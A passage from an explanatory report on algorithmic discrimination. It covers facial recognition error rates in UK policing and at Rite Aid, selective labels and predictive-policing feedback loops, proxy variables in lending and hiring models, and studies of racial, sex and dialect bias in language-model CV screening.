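| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the error rate was 3.0 per cent for Asian women and 5.3 per cent for Asian men. White women had almost no errors at that threshold, so the ratio between the rates for Black and White women is unreliable, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The low rate for Black men also suggests that skin colour alone cannot explain the errors. The laboratory did not investigate whether the training data caused them.

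Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches but creates a smaller gap between groups in how often the software finds the right person. It did so in 98 per cent of searches for Asian volunteers, 91 per cent for White volunteers and 87 per cent for Black volunteers. The higher threshold also gives detectives fewer names. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep using a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

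Who turns up in the results also depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its figures as if searches followed the ethnic and gender mix of arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would then make up 9 per cent of the top false candidates but only 1 per cent of arrests, while white men would make up 29 per cent of those candidates and 69 per cent of arrests. Without a threshold, the results would follow the mix of searches much more closely. However, the calculation still uses the test's evenly balanced database, and the real database is surely not balanced.

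The Home Office has known about the problem for some time. *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's answer to Parliament, dates the first draft findings to March 2024. Cognitec said later versions of its software had significantly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reported that the government has bought a different program, from Idemia, in which the National Physical Laboratory found "no significant demographic variation in performance". *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2026), another ministerial answer, made a narrower claim in February, that police can use the new program at settings that show no statistically significant bias. The program was not yet in service at that time.

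NEC's older NeoFace program shows why the match threshold matters. In a 2023 test that ID Tech Wire described, the program made no false matches at a threshold of 0.64 and one at 0.62, but at 0.58 and below, Black people again had significantly more false matches than other people.

Meanwhile the government relies on trained staff to check the matches, according to its *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test. This safeguard is limited because people are poor at comparing strangers' faces. Grother lists unfamiliarity with a demographic group as one of the conditions in which they do much worse than software. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). They also found that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people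 from ethnic minorities more often.

The same inspectors found that officers were searching with blurred pictures and pictures of several people. The laboratory's volunteers posed for sharp, well-framed photographs, so its sample differs from the images police submit. Grother showed that the software can rate two strangers as similar when the images are very small, so false matches may be more common in real searches than in the test.

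### Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Staff received an alert when a customer resembled someone on the company's list. They followed, confronted and sometimes banned people because of these alerts, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, brought a case in 2023. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) summarises the agency's allegation that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology in its stores.

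The Rite Aid case is good evidence of harm but much weaker evidence that poor training data caused it. In its complaint, the agency also blamed the watch list's poor-quality pictures and the company's failure to test the system's accuracy before using it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that false positives were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. That gap could come from the software, the pictures or both. Rite Aid could have found it by counting false positives at each store, without knowing how the vendor had trained the software.

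Facial recognition errors can do more harm when they lead police to arrest the wrong person. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine such arrests documented in the United States by March 2026. Most of the people arrested were not white, but one was a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail.

### Labels that exist only for people someone checked

Developers of face recognition know who is in each test photograph, so they can mark every answer right or wrong. A benefits office usually cannot do this, because it does not find every overpayment. In the earlier example, the true rate of overpayment was 10 per cent in both groups, but the office found 15 of the 20 overpayments to people born abroad and only 45 of the 80 to everyone else.

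To train its next model, the office must decide how to handle the 850 claims it never checked. If it leaves them out, people born abroad appear half as risky as the others, with overpayments in 15 of 60 claims (25 per cent) against 45 of 90 (50 per cent). If it treats unchecked claims as correct, people born abroad appear a third riskier, at 15 of 200 (7.5 per cent) against 45 of 800 (5.6 per cent). Both results are wrong, though they come from the same records. Rotterdam and Amsterdam each trained a welfare-fraud model on past investigations, so real offices face this problem too.

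A bank has a similar difficulty, because if it refuses an applicant as a suspected fraudster, it never learns whether the person was honest. Pombal and colleagues simulated this by altering the training labels but not the test data. When they marked honest applicants in one group as fraudulent until its fraud rate seemed twice as high, models wrongly flagged more of that group. When they instead took a group that did have twice the fraud rate and erased fraud labels until the rates looked equal, the errors tended to balance between groups. Missing labels can therefore hurt or help a group. A real bank does not know which is happening, because nobody checked whether the applicants it refused were honest.

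The reliable solution is to investigate some cases at random. The IRS does this for research, which let Elzayn and colleagues compare its audit choices with what taxpayers actually owed. In the benefits office, 100 random investigations would find about 10 overpayments. They would also burden about 90 people who had not been overpaid, but they would give the office its only unbiased labels.

### When a system's output becomes its next training data

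The problem gets worse if the office keeps retraining the model on its own investigations. Researchers have studied this kind of feedback most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of where drug users lived. The estimates, based on census data and a national health survey, showed drug users across much of the city, but the recorded arrests were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas. When Lum and Isaac fed the police records into a published algorithm from the company PredPol, it sent simulated patrols back to the same areas. The patrols targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the estimated rates of drug use were similar.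 The researchers then assumed that police would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the gap between its predictions for those areas and for the rest of the city widened.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, models predictive policing as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood it represents and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

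Suppose officers find an offence on half of their visits to each of two neighbourhoods, North and South. The urn starts with 60 balls for North and 40 for South because police used to favour North. In the next 100 patrols, officers visit North about 60 times and find 30 offences, and visit South about 40 times and find 20. Adding a ball for each offence brings the urn to 90 and 60, and another 100 patrols bring it to 120 and 80. North still gets 60 per cent of the patrols, and more data from this process will not correct the error. In any single run, North's share shifts by chance at first, then settles near the level it reached in the early draws.

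The result is more extreme if the neighbourhoods' crime rates really differ. Suppose officers find an offence on 60 per cent of visits to North and 40 per cent of visits to South, and the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each. If patrols should be proportional to crime, North ought to get 60 per cent of them. The table shows the average numbers of balls, with the urn updated after every 100 patrols.

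| Patrols so far | Original urn (North/South) | North's share | Corrected urn (North/South) | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 50.0% | 50/50 | 50.0% |
| 100 | 80/70 | 53.3% | 65/60 | 52.0% |
| 200 | 112/89 | 55.8% | 80/70 | 53.3% |
| 300 | 145/106 | 57.8% | 95/80 | 54.3% |
| 400 | 180/123 | 59.4% | 110/90 | 55.0% |
| 500 | 216/139 | 60.7% | 125/100 | 55.5% |

In the original urn, North's share of patrols passes the correct level before the 500th patrol and keeps rising. It is about three quarters after 4,000 patrols, and in the long run North gets practically all of them. Its share grows because it has more crime per visit and because its larger record brings more visits.

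Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some discoveries. An offence found in North adds a ball only with a probability equal to South's current share of the urn, and the reverse applies in South. If p is North's share, each patrol adds on average p × 0.6 × (1 − p) balls for North and (1 − p) × 0.4 × p for South. The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both, so the urn gains three North balls for every two South balls however the patrols are distributed, and North's share approaches 60 per cent. A police force could apply this correction to the records it feeds into a commercial program without seeing the program's code. But the correction only protects against feedback from patrols. If officers overlook offences in one neighbourhood while patrolling it, the find rates are wrong and the corrected shares will be wrong too.

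Evidence from real deployments only partly supports the model. Most burglaries and car thefts enter the records because victims report them, regardless of where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. The Oakland simulation tested PredPol's algorithm on drug arrests, the kind of data most prone to feedback, which PredPol said it did not use.

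In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler (2018) compared days when officers followed an algorithm's predictions with days when they followed those of human analysts. The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, and the comparison could not show whether arrests were already biased under both methods. It also did not follow patrols through years of retraining, as a test of a runaway loop would need to. Journalists at The Markup and Gizmodo later obtained millions of PredPol predictions and found them concentrated in poorer neighbourhoods with fewer white residents. Feedback could explain that pattern, but victims' reports alone could also produce it. The urn model is best treated as a proof that a loop can run away when police discover most of the recorded crime themselves.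 Nobody seems to have measured how far this has happened in a working system.

### Comparing missing people with wrong labels

Few studies have compared poor coverage directly with other faults in the data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did so using five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. They introduced faults into the training data in controlled ways, then tested the models on unaltered data.

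To simulate under-representation, the researchers removed 20 per cent, 80 per cent or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To simulate label bias, they changed a share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, for instance by recording well-paid women as badly paid. They measured how well the other features revealed a person's group by training a second model to guess it from those features. The model's score, shown in the table as proxy strength, is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group and a random member of the other in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

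The other columns show the gap in true positive rates, which is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members with a favourable label whom the model correctly identifies. In the two sets of medical images, the favourable label is the presence of a condition, because it leads to treatment.

| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Original gap | Group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed | Proxy strength |
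|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| High income, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Low violent crime, non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
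| Chest disease, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin tumours, people with very dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the whole group from the training data significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight cases: women's incomes and women's chest X-rays. In the income case, mislabelling a fifth of the well-paid women did as much damage as leaving out every woman.

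Label bias did the most harm where the data contained strong proxies for group membership. If a model can identify women from other features, it learns to give them low scores, while men's scores hardly change. With weak proxies it cannot separate the groups, so the false labels lower everyone's scores. In the employment data, the true positive rate fell for white people too, so the gap was small even though label bias did harm. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely tied to the group, label bias widened the gap less.

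They also found that in six of the eight cases with 20 per cent of labels changed, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap than including it. In most of these, however, the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The result is a reason to check labels before adding people, but it is too weak to justify leaving anyone out.

The comparison has other limits. Removing 80 per cent of a group and changing some percentage of its labels can't be measured on a common scale, so "more harmful" depends on how common each fault is in practice. Few real datasets would come close to having every favourable label changed. The supposedly clean test data may already contain biased labels, particularly the reoffending records, which depend on whom the police arrest. The researchers also divided people into only two groups at a time, which could hide a small subgroup like the Black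 women in the British test.

The findings fit the fraud experiments better than they fit face recognition, probably because the tasks differ. A long employment history tends to predict a high income for women as well as men, so a model can learn the rule from data on men. But a model seems to need Ghanaian faces in its training data to learn to tell them apart. The labels in face recognition are also more dependable, since the name attached to a photograph is usually right.

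### Whether to collect more data

Collecting more data from an underrepresented group is worthwhile only if there is reason to think the model would learn something new from it. In face recognition, there was some reason to think so. A year after *Gender Shades*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the programs and found that error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft, 4.1 per cent for Megvii and 17.0 per cent for IBM. Microsoft said it had broadened its training data, but it had also improved the classifier.

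The other failings require different data. A model for farming towns needs claims from farming towns, and a million more claims from the capital would not replace them. An office with selective labels needs to investigate some cases chosen at random, and a police force with a feedback loop needs to know which records came from its own patrols. If the labels are biased, adding more labels with the same bias will make the model more confident in the same mistake.

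Ceccon and colleagues do not want their results used as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend that an organisation with only a few well-labelled records from a disadvantaged group save them for testing, because a larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the group's error rate. If the benefits office tests its model on 50 seasonal workers' claims and gets 5 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 3 to 22 per cent. With 50 errors in 500 claims, the range narrows to about 8 to 13 per cent, which is precise enough to show whether seasonal workers fare worse than everyone else.

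## How can a model discriminate without being given race or sex?

Neither the health-cost algorithm nor the IRS's audit models used race, yet both disadvantaged Black people. Computer scientists call removing the protected characteristic from a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness". *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (Xiang, 2021) notes that they widely consider it naive. Sometimes the remaining features reveal group membership, and the model works much as it did before. In other cases, they reveal too little about membership, so the model applies patterns that hold for everyone else to the group's members.

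### How harmless features add up to race

Suppose a bank trains a model on 1,000 past loans, half to Black customers and half to white customers. The customers live in two postcodes, North and South. North contains a university, so low-income white students live there alongside Black professionals. In South, most white customers have high incomes and most Black customers have low ones.

| Postcode and income | Black customers | White customers | Recorded default rate |
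|---|---|---|---|
| North, low income | 50 | 200 | 12% |
| North, high income | 200 | 50 | 18% |
| South, low income | 200 | 50 | 18% |
| South, high income | 50 | 200 | 12% |

Each postcode has equal numbers of Black and white customers, and so does each income band. Someone who knew only a customer's postcode, or only their income band, could guess their race no better than chance. Someone who knew both could guess correctly for 800 of the 1,000 customers.

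In reality, 10 per cent of both white and Black customers failed to repay. But the bank's staff gave white customers an extra month before recording a default, so the records show a default rate of 10 per cent for white customers and 20 per cent for Black customers.

A model that used race would predict those two figures. If the bank refused everyone with a predicted rate above 15 per cent, it would refuse every Black applicant and no white ones. So the bank deletes race and retrains the model, which now predicts the rates in the last column. From a similar set of applicants, the bank now refuses 400 of the 500 Black people and 100 of the 500 white people. Most of the gap remains, and 100 white applicants are now refused loans because they live and earn like the bank's Black customers.

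Deleting the postcode as well would close the gap here, because the model would then predict 15 per cent for everyone. This is rarely as easy for real lenders, who use dozens or hundreds of features. Many of these help to predict default, so each deletion reduces accuracy, and the remaining features can stand in for the deleted one. It is better to correct the label. With the true defaults, all four rates would be 10 per cent and the bank would refuse nobody.

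### What makes a feature a proxy

Tschantz (2022) writes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that almost everyone condemns proxy discrimination but people disagree about what it is. The simplest definition is that a feature is a proxy for race if it correlates with race. By this definition, nearly every feature is a proxy, at least weakly. Whether a feature counts also depends on the population examined, since it could correlate strongly with race in Atlanta and not at all in Georgia as a whole. The definition also includes features that seem innocent. For example, the gene variant behind sickle cell anaemia is more common among Black people, but a model can use a test for the variant to predict the disease without relying on race, because the variant causes the disease.

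In 2020 the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a narrower definition, under which proxy discrimination occurs only when a feature is useful because it correlates with the protected characteristic. One way to check is to retrain the model with race included and see whether it relies less on the suspect feature. In the lending example, postcode and income would no longer help to predict default, because within each race the recorded default rate is the same in all four rows. Including race would not reduce the model's reliance on the sickle cell test.

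This check can mislead. Tschantz gives the example of two features that predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, a common training method, splits the weight evenly between them when it has both, but gives all the weight to one when it has only that one. An auditor who suspected either feature would therefore conclude that it was a proxy for the other. The check also requires data on race, which many companies avoid collecting. And the law restricts the use of race in lending models, so a lender that runs the check can't simply switch to the model that includes it.

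Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, largely avoid the dispute over proxies. They point out that people may accept a feature as legitimate even if it is strongly correlated with race or sex, such as education in hiring. Tschantz concludes that whether a feature is a proxy is a matter of degree, and that a strict ban on proxies would either cover too little or forbid almost all classification.

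The wording can matter in law. In 2019 the US housing department proposed a rule that would have protected users of a predictive model from disparate impact claims if the model's inputs included no substitutes or "close proxies" for protected characteristics. The bank in the example might well have qualified for this protection, since neither postcode nor income is a close proxy by itself. The department dropped the provision in 2020, calling it premature.

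A designer can quickly decide which features to examine by checking how strongly they correlate with race, preferably in combination. Retraining the model with race as an input gives better evidence of how the model uses a feature. Neither method can show whether the resulting disparity is justified.

### Amazon's CV tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources, describes 500 models for different jobs and locations. The team trained each model to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in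 "women's chess club captain", and CVs from graduates of two women's colleges.

Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms, but the models still used tens of thousands of others. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Someone listing proxies for sex would be unlikely to think of these verbs.

The shortage of women in the data, to which Reuters attributes the bias, can't be the whole explanation. If Amazon had hired the same share of its female and male applicants, the word "women's" would have been useless for predicting who got hired. Perhaps recruiters had favoured men, which would have biased the label. Or perhaps the models rewarded resemblance to the typical past applicant, so anything unusual counted against a candidate. Reuters does not report what the models predicted, and outsiders have never examined them, though they have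 examined the hiring models of another company, pymetrics.

It is also unclear whether the tool kept any woman from being hired. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people, with results that Dastin's sources described as almost random.

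### Earnest and the default rate of the applicant's college

Until September 2017, the student lender Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included a feature that people had chosen by hand, the cohort default rate of the applicant's college. This is a government figure for how often a college's former students default. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, the feature contributed points to a scorecard that affected both approval and interest rates. The state alleged that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

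Two nurses could have the same salary and no missed payments, yet one would get a worse loan offer because other people from her college had defaulted. If Black and Hispanic borrowers more often attended colleges with high default rates, they would get these worse offers more often.

Under the correlation definition, then, the college default rate was a proxy for race. Under the narrower definition this is uncertain, because the rate might predict repayment through the quality of the teaching or the wealth of students' families, whatever their race. Retraining the model with race as an input could have helped to settle this, but the state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement also contains no figures for the size of the gap.

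Applicants would have struggled to discover the problem themselves. When employees refused a loan by hand, they had to pick the reason from a menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational factors. Employees then picked a different reason, so the explanation an applicant read might not have mentioned that their college had counted against them.

The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate the earlier model's decisions. Replicating old decisions can preserve the effect of a feature that has since been deleted. If the copied decisions included any from before September 2017, the new model could have learned the old penalty through other features correlated with the deleted one.

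Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the college default rate and school rankings. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) dates the announcement to 10 July 2025.

### Sparse credit files

A lender that avoided every proxy could still serve a group badly if it had too little information about the group's members. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white residents in each neighbourhood default equally often, the bank's scores are perfectly calibrated, but it still refuses reliable people who live in risky neighbourhoods, much as banks did under the illegal practice of redlining. A bank might do this deliberately out of prejudice or accidentally through inexperience.

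The information missing from a credit file often does not exist. Suppose the average applicant has an 8 per cent risk of default and the bank lends to anyone below 5 per cent. Ann has had twelve accounts over fifteen years, and the model correctly predicts a risk of 3 per cent. Maria is just as reliable, but her file contains only a credit card she opened last year. With so little evidence, the best prediction is closer to the average, perhaps 6 per cent, so the bank refuses her. That figure may be right on average for people with files like hers, some of whom are much riskier. The uncertainty hurts reliable borrowers because their predicted risk moves towards the average, which is too high to qualify. If the bank lent to anyone below 10 per cent, the average would qualify, and the same uncertainty would help risky borrowers get loans.

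Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this problem in the US mortgage market. They linked TransUnion's credit records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 with data on names and addresses, from which they estimated race and ethnicity. Applicants who didn't get a mortgage couldn't default on it, so Blattner and Nelson used other debts to measure default for all applicants. They counted an applicant as having defaulted if the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying.

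They then tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. It ranked a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter in the right order 7 per cent less often for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent less often for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 features, to test whether the gap came from the model or the data. The gap barely narrowed when they trained a separate model for each group or gave the groups equal weight. So neither leaving out race nor having too few minority applicants was the main cause.

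Differences in applicants' credit files explained much more of the gap in accuracy. The score's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes the next one harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson sorted the files into nine types by length, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Differences in how common these types were in each group accounted for 0.025 of the 0.054 gap between minority applicants and others, or 46 per cent. In the comparison by income, the share was 53 per cent.

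Blattner and Nelson call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It covers past defaults as well as thin files, so thin files alone explain less than half of the gap. The rest is concentrated among people with no recorded default, and adding data on payday loans did not reduce it. The researchers suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict, which no scoring method could easily fix.

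In a simulation of lenders' decisions, making credit scores equally precise across groups would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half, though that figure depends on assumptions about how risk and error are distributed. Imprecise scores can also perpetuate themselves, because people who are refused loans can't build up a credit history by repaying them.

### When leaving out sex or race makes predictions worse

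Leaving out a protected characteristic can cause discrimination. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The score does not account for sex, although women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who detained everyone above a fixed score would therefore jail some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

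Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. The comparison assumes that the records are equally accurate for both sexes. If police are less likely to arrest a woman for the same offence, part of the difference is label bias, and a score that used sex would reproduce that bias.

Diabetes is a cleaner example because the label comes from a blood test. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses survey data on about 18,000 American adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. It draws on a longer analysis in the updated version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023). Screening is usually worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5 per cent.

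The model without race predicts a risk of 1.15 per cent for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, so the patient gets no test. Among Asian patients with that predicted risk, the true rate is close to 2 per cent. The model predicts 1.9 per cent for a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, when the true figure is 1.3 per cent. Overall, nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients would miss a test they should have, and about 9 per cent of white patients would have one they don't need.

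In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), Coots, Saghafian and colleagues found that the errors from leaving out race persisted when they added waist size, family history, income, insurance and several other details. A dozen features were not enough to replace race here, although two were enough to reveal it in the invented bank, and there seems to be no way to know in advance which will happen.

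Coots and colleagues also measured how much the errors matter to patients, and their results weaken the case for using race. They set the cost of a screening at 1 and the benefit of finding diabetes at 70, so screening is worthwhile if the risk is above 1/70, or about 1.4 per cent. A patient with a true risk of 2 per cent has an expected gain of 0.02 × 70 − 1 = 0.4, or $40 if a screening costs $100. Most patients get the same recommendation whether or not the model uses race, and the rest are close to the threshold, where the expected gain or loss from screening is small. Using race brought an average gain of nearly $8 for each Asian patient, $1.60 for each white patient and only a few cents for each Black or Hispanic patient.

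A clinic that fears losing patients' trust could reasonably give up gains of that size. But if the country could screen only the riskiest half of adults, the threshold would rise to about 6 per cent, and a missed test would harm a patient at that threshold far more. The researchers estimate that the benefit to minorities of including race would then be about ten times as large.

### CVs and other free text

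A CV has no separate column for sex that somebody could delete, as a table of data does. A model can use anything in the CV as a feature, including clues to race or sex such as the applicant's name, netball team, church or turns of phrase. Welfare officials create similar clues when they write about claimants. In Rotterdam, a fraud model used caseworkers' judgements of how well people spoke Dutch. Removing names is not enough to prevent this, since *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test in which nine language models could detect applicants' identities from the prose of CVs without names.

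Most studies of language models that screen CVs copy a method from labour economics. Researchers take one CV, attach names that suggest different races or sexes, and compare the results. Since nothing else changes, the name must cause any consistent difference.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job description. They used more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-sounding names in 85.1 per cent of the tests and women's names in only 11.1 per cent. These percentages measure how often a preference appeared, so a very small preference would count as much as a large one.

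Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues (2025) had five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs. On average, women scored higher than equally qualified men, while Black men scored lower. These differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Also in 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, which favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

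*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found much smaller gaps. It gave each model 24,024 pairs of CVs and asked whether to call the applicant back. Each pair had one CV with a Black-sounding name and one with a white-sounding name. The table shows the results for four models released between February and April 2026.

| Model | Call-back rate | Only white applicant called | Only Black applicant called | Gap in favour of Black applicants |
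|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 pairs | 792 pairs | 1.04 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 pairs | 904 pairs | 0.14 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 pairs | 354 pairs | 0.67 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 pairs | 895 pairs | 1.60 points |

The gap for GPT-5.4-mini is small enough to be due to chance, but the model still gave different answers to the two CVs in 1,775 pairs, or 7 per cent. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but some names may help or hurt a candidate in ways that an average by race doesn't show.

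*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable effect of names when they tested applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. They registered 36 comparisons in advance, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

### Why the CV studies disagree

The results differ partly because the studies tested different kinds of system. The models Wilson and Caliskan tested measure the similarity of texts, so they can easily reproduce associations between names and occupations in the writing they were trained on. Companies train chat models further, partly to avoid open prejudice, and a name is an obvious cue to race or sex. This training may have removed or even reversed the old preference, which would fit the results, but none of these studies isolated its effect.

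Whether a model rates or ranks candidates can also affect whether it discriminates. A model that rates one CV at a time can give two equal candidates the same score, such as 8 out of 10. If it has to rank them, it must put one first, and a preference too slight to change the scores can decide the order every time. Vohra and Ravikiran found that switching between rating and ranking made nearly as much difference as the demographic effects they were looking for.

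The context in a prompt can also create a gap. Karvonen and Marks found little bias with the simple prompts from earlier studies, but gaps appeared when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The call-back rates in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* were 49 to 78 per cent, far higher than most employers', so the gaps it found may not reflect those in selective hiring.

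Studies signal race and sex in different ways. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment* (2026) stated each candidate's race or sex explicitly and varied the wording of the job advert. It tested six models, including Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Adverts with stereotypically masculine language lowered women's scores, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every comparison goes the same way. Language that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered the scores of non-white candidates by much more, 0.65 to 0.76. When the researchers removed the explicit statements of race or sex, they found that these had been the main cause of the effects. The results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when an employer's model has to infer race from the name on a CV.

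These set-ups differ too much for any single figure for "bias in language models" to be meaningful. An employer needs to test the model it uses with its own prompt and job adverts, and with a realistic cut-off.

### Dialect

Dialect is a less obvious cue than names, which developers know to look for. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning. Without ever mentioning race, they asked the models to describe the writer, suggest a job for the writer, or decide a hypothetical trial in which the text was the only evidence.

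The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They also convicted these speakers more often, in 68.7 per cent of cases compared with 62.1 per cent for speakers of standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty 27.7 per cent of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8 per cent for speakers of standard English. Yet when the researchers asked some of the same models about Black people directly, the answers were mostly favourable. Training with human feedback had reduced the open prejudice but had not changed how the models responded to dialect.

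The experiment's measurements are now mainly of historical interest, since its newest model was GPT-4 and no court decides cases this way. Later evidence suggests that newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Minh Duc Bui, Carolin Holtermann and colleagues compared seven regional dialects with standard German. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with more negative traits and made less favorable decisions about them. Unlike in the American study, stating outright that someone spoke a dialect made the bias stronger.

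Much less is known about how the models of late 2026 respond to African American English. The small gaps in the recent name tests do not settle this question, because the 2024 experiment found prejudice against the dialect in models that generated favorable descriptions of its speakers. Few people write a CV in dialect, but many employers now also collect chat messages and transcripts of recorded interviews, where removing the applicant's name would not remove the dialect.

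## Why do these errors so often fall on people with low incomes?

A welfare agency can only look for overpayments among the people it pays, and most of them have little money. This alone means that many of the people it wrongly flags are poor. Other common explanations are that agencies hold more data on people who claim benefits than on most others, and that a model's input features may record hardship itself, such as debts or a shared flat. A wrong flag also does more damage to someone with no savings and little means to appeal.

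Most of the evidence comes from European benefit agencies that use machine learning, which derives its rules from past cases. Several well-known scandals, such as Australia's Robodebt, came instead from fixed rules that officials wrote.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

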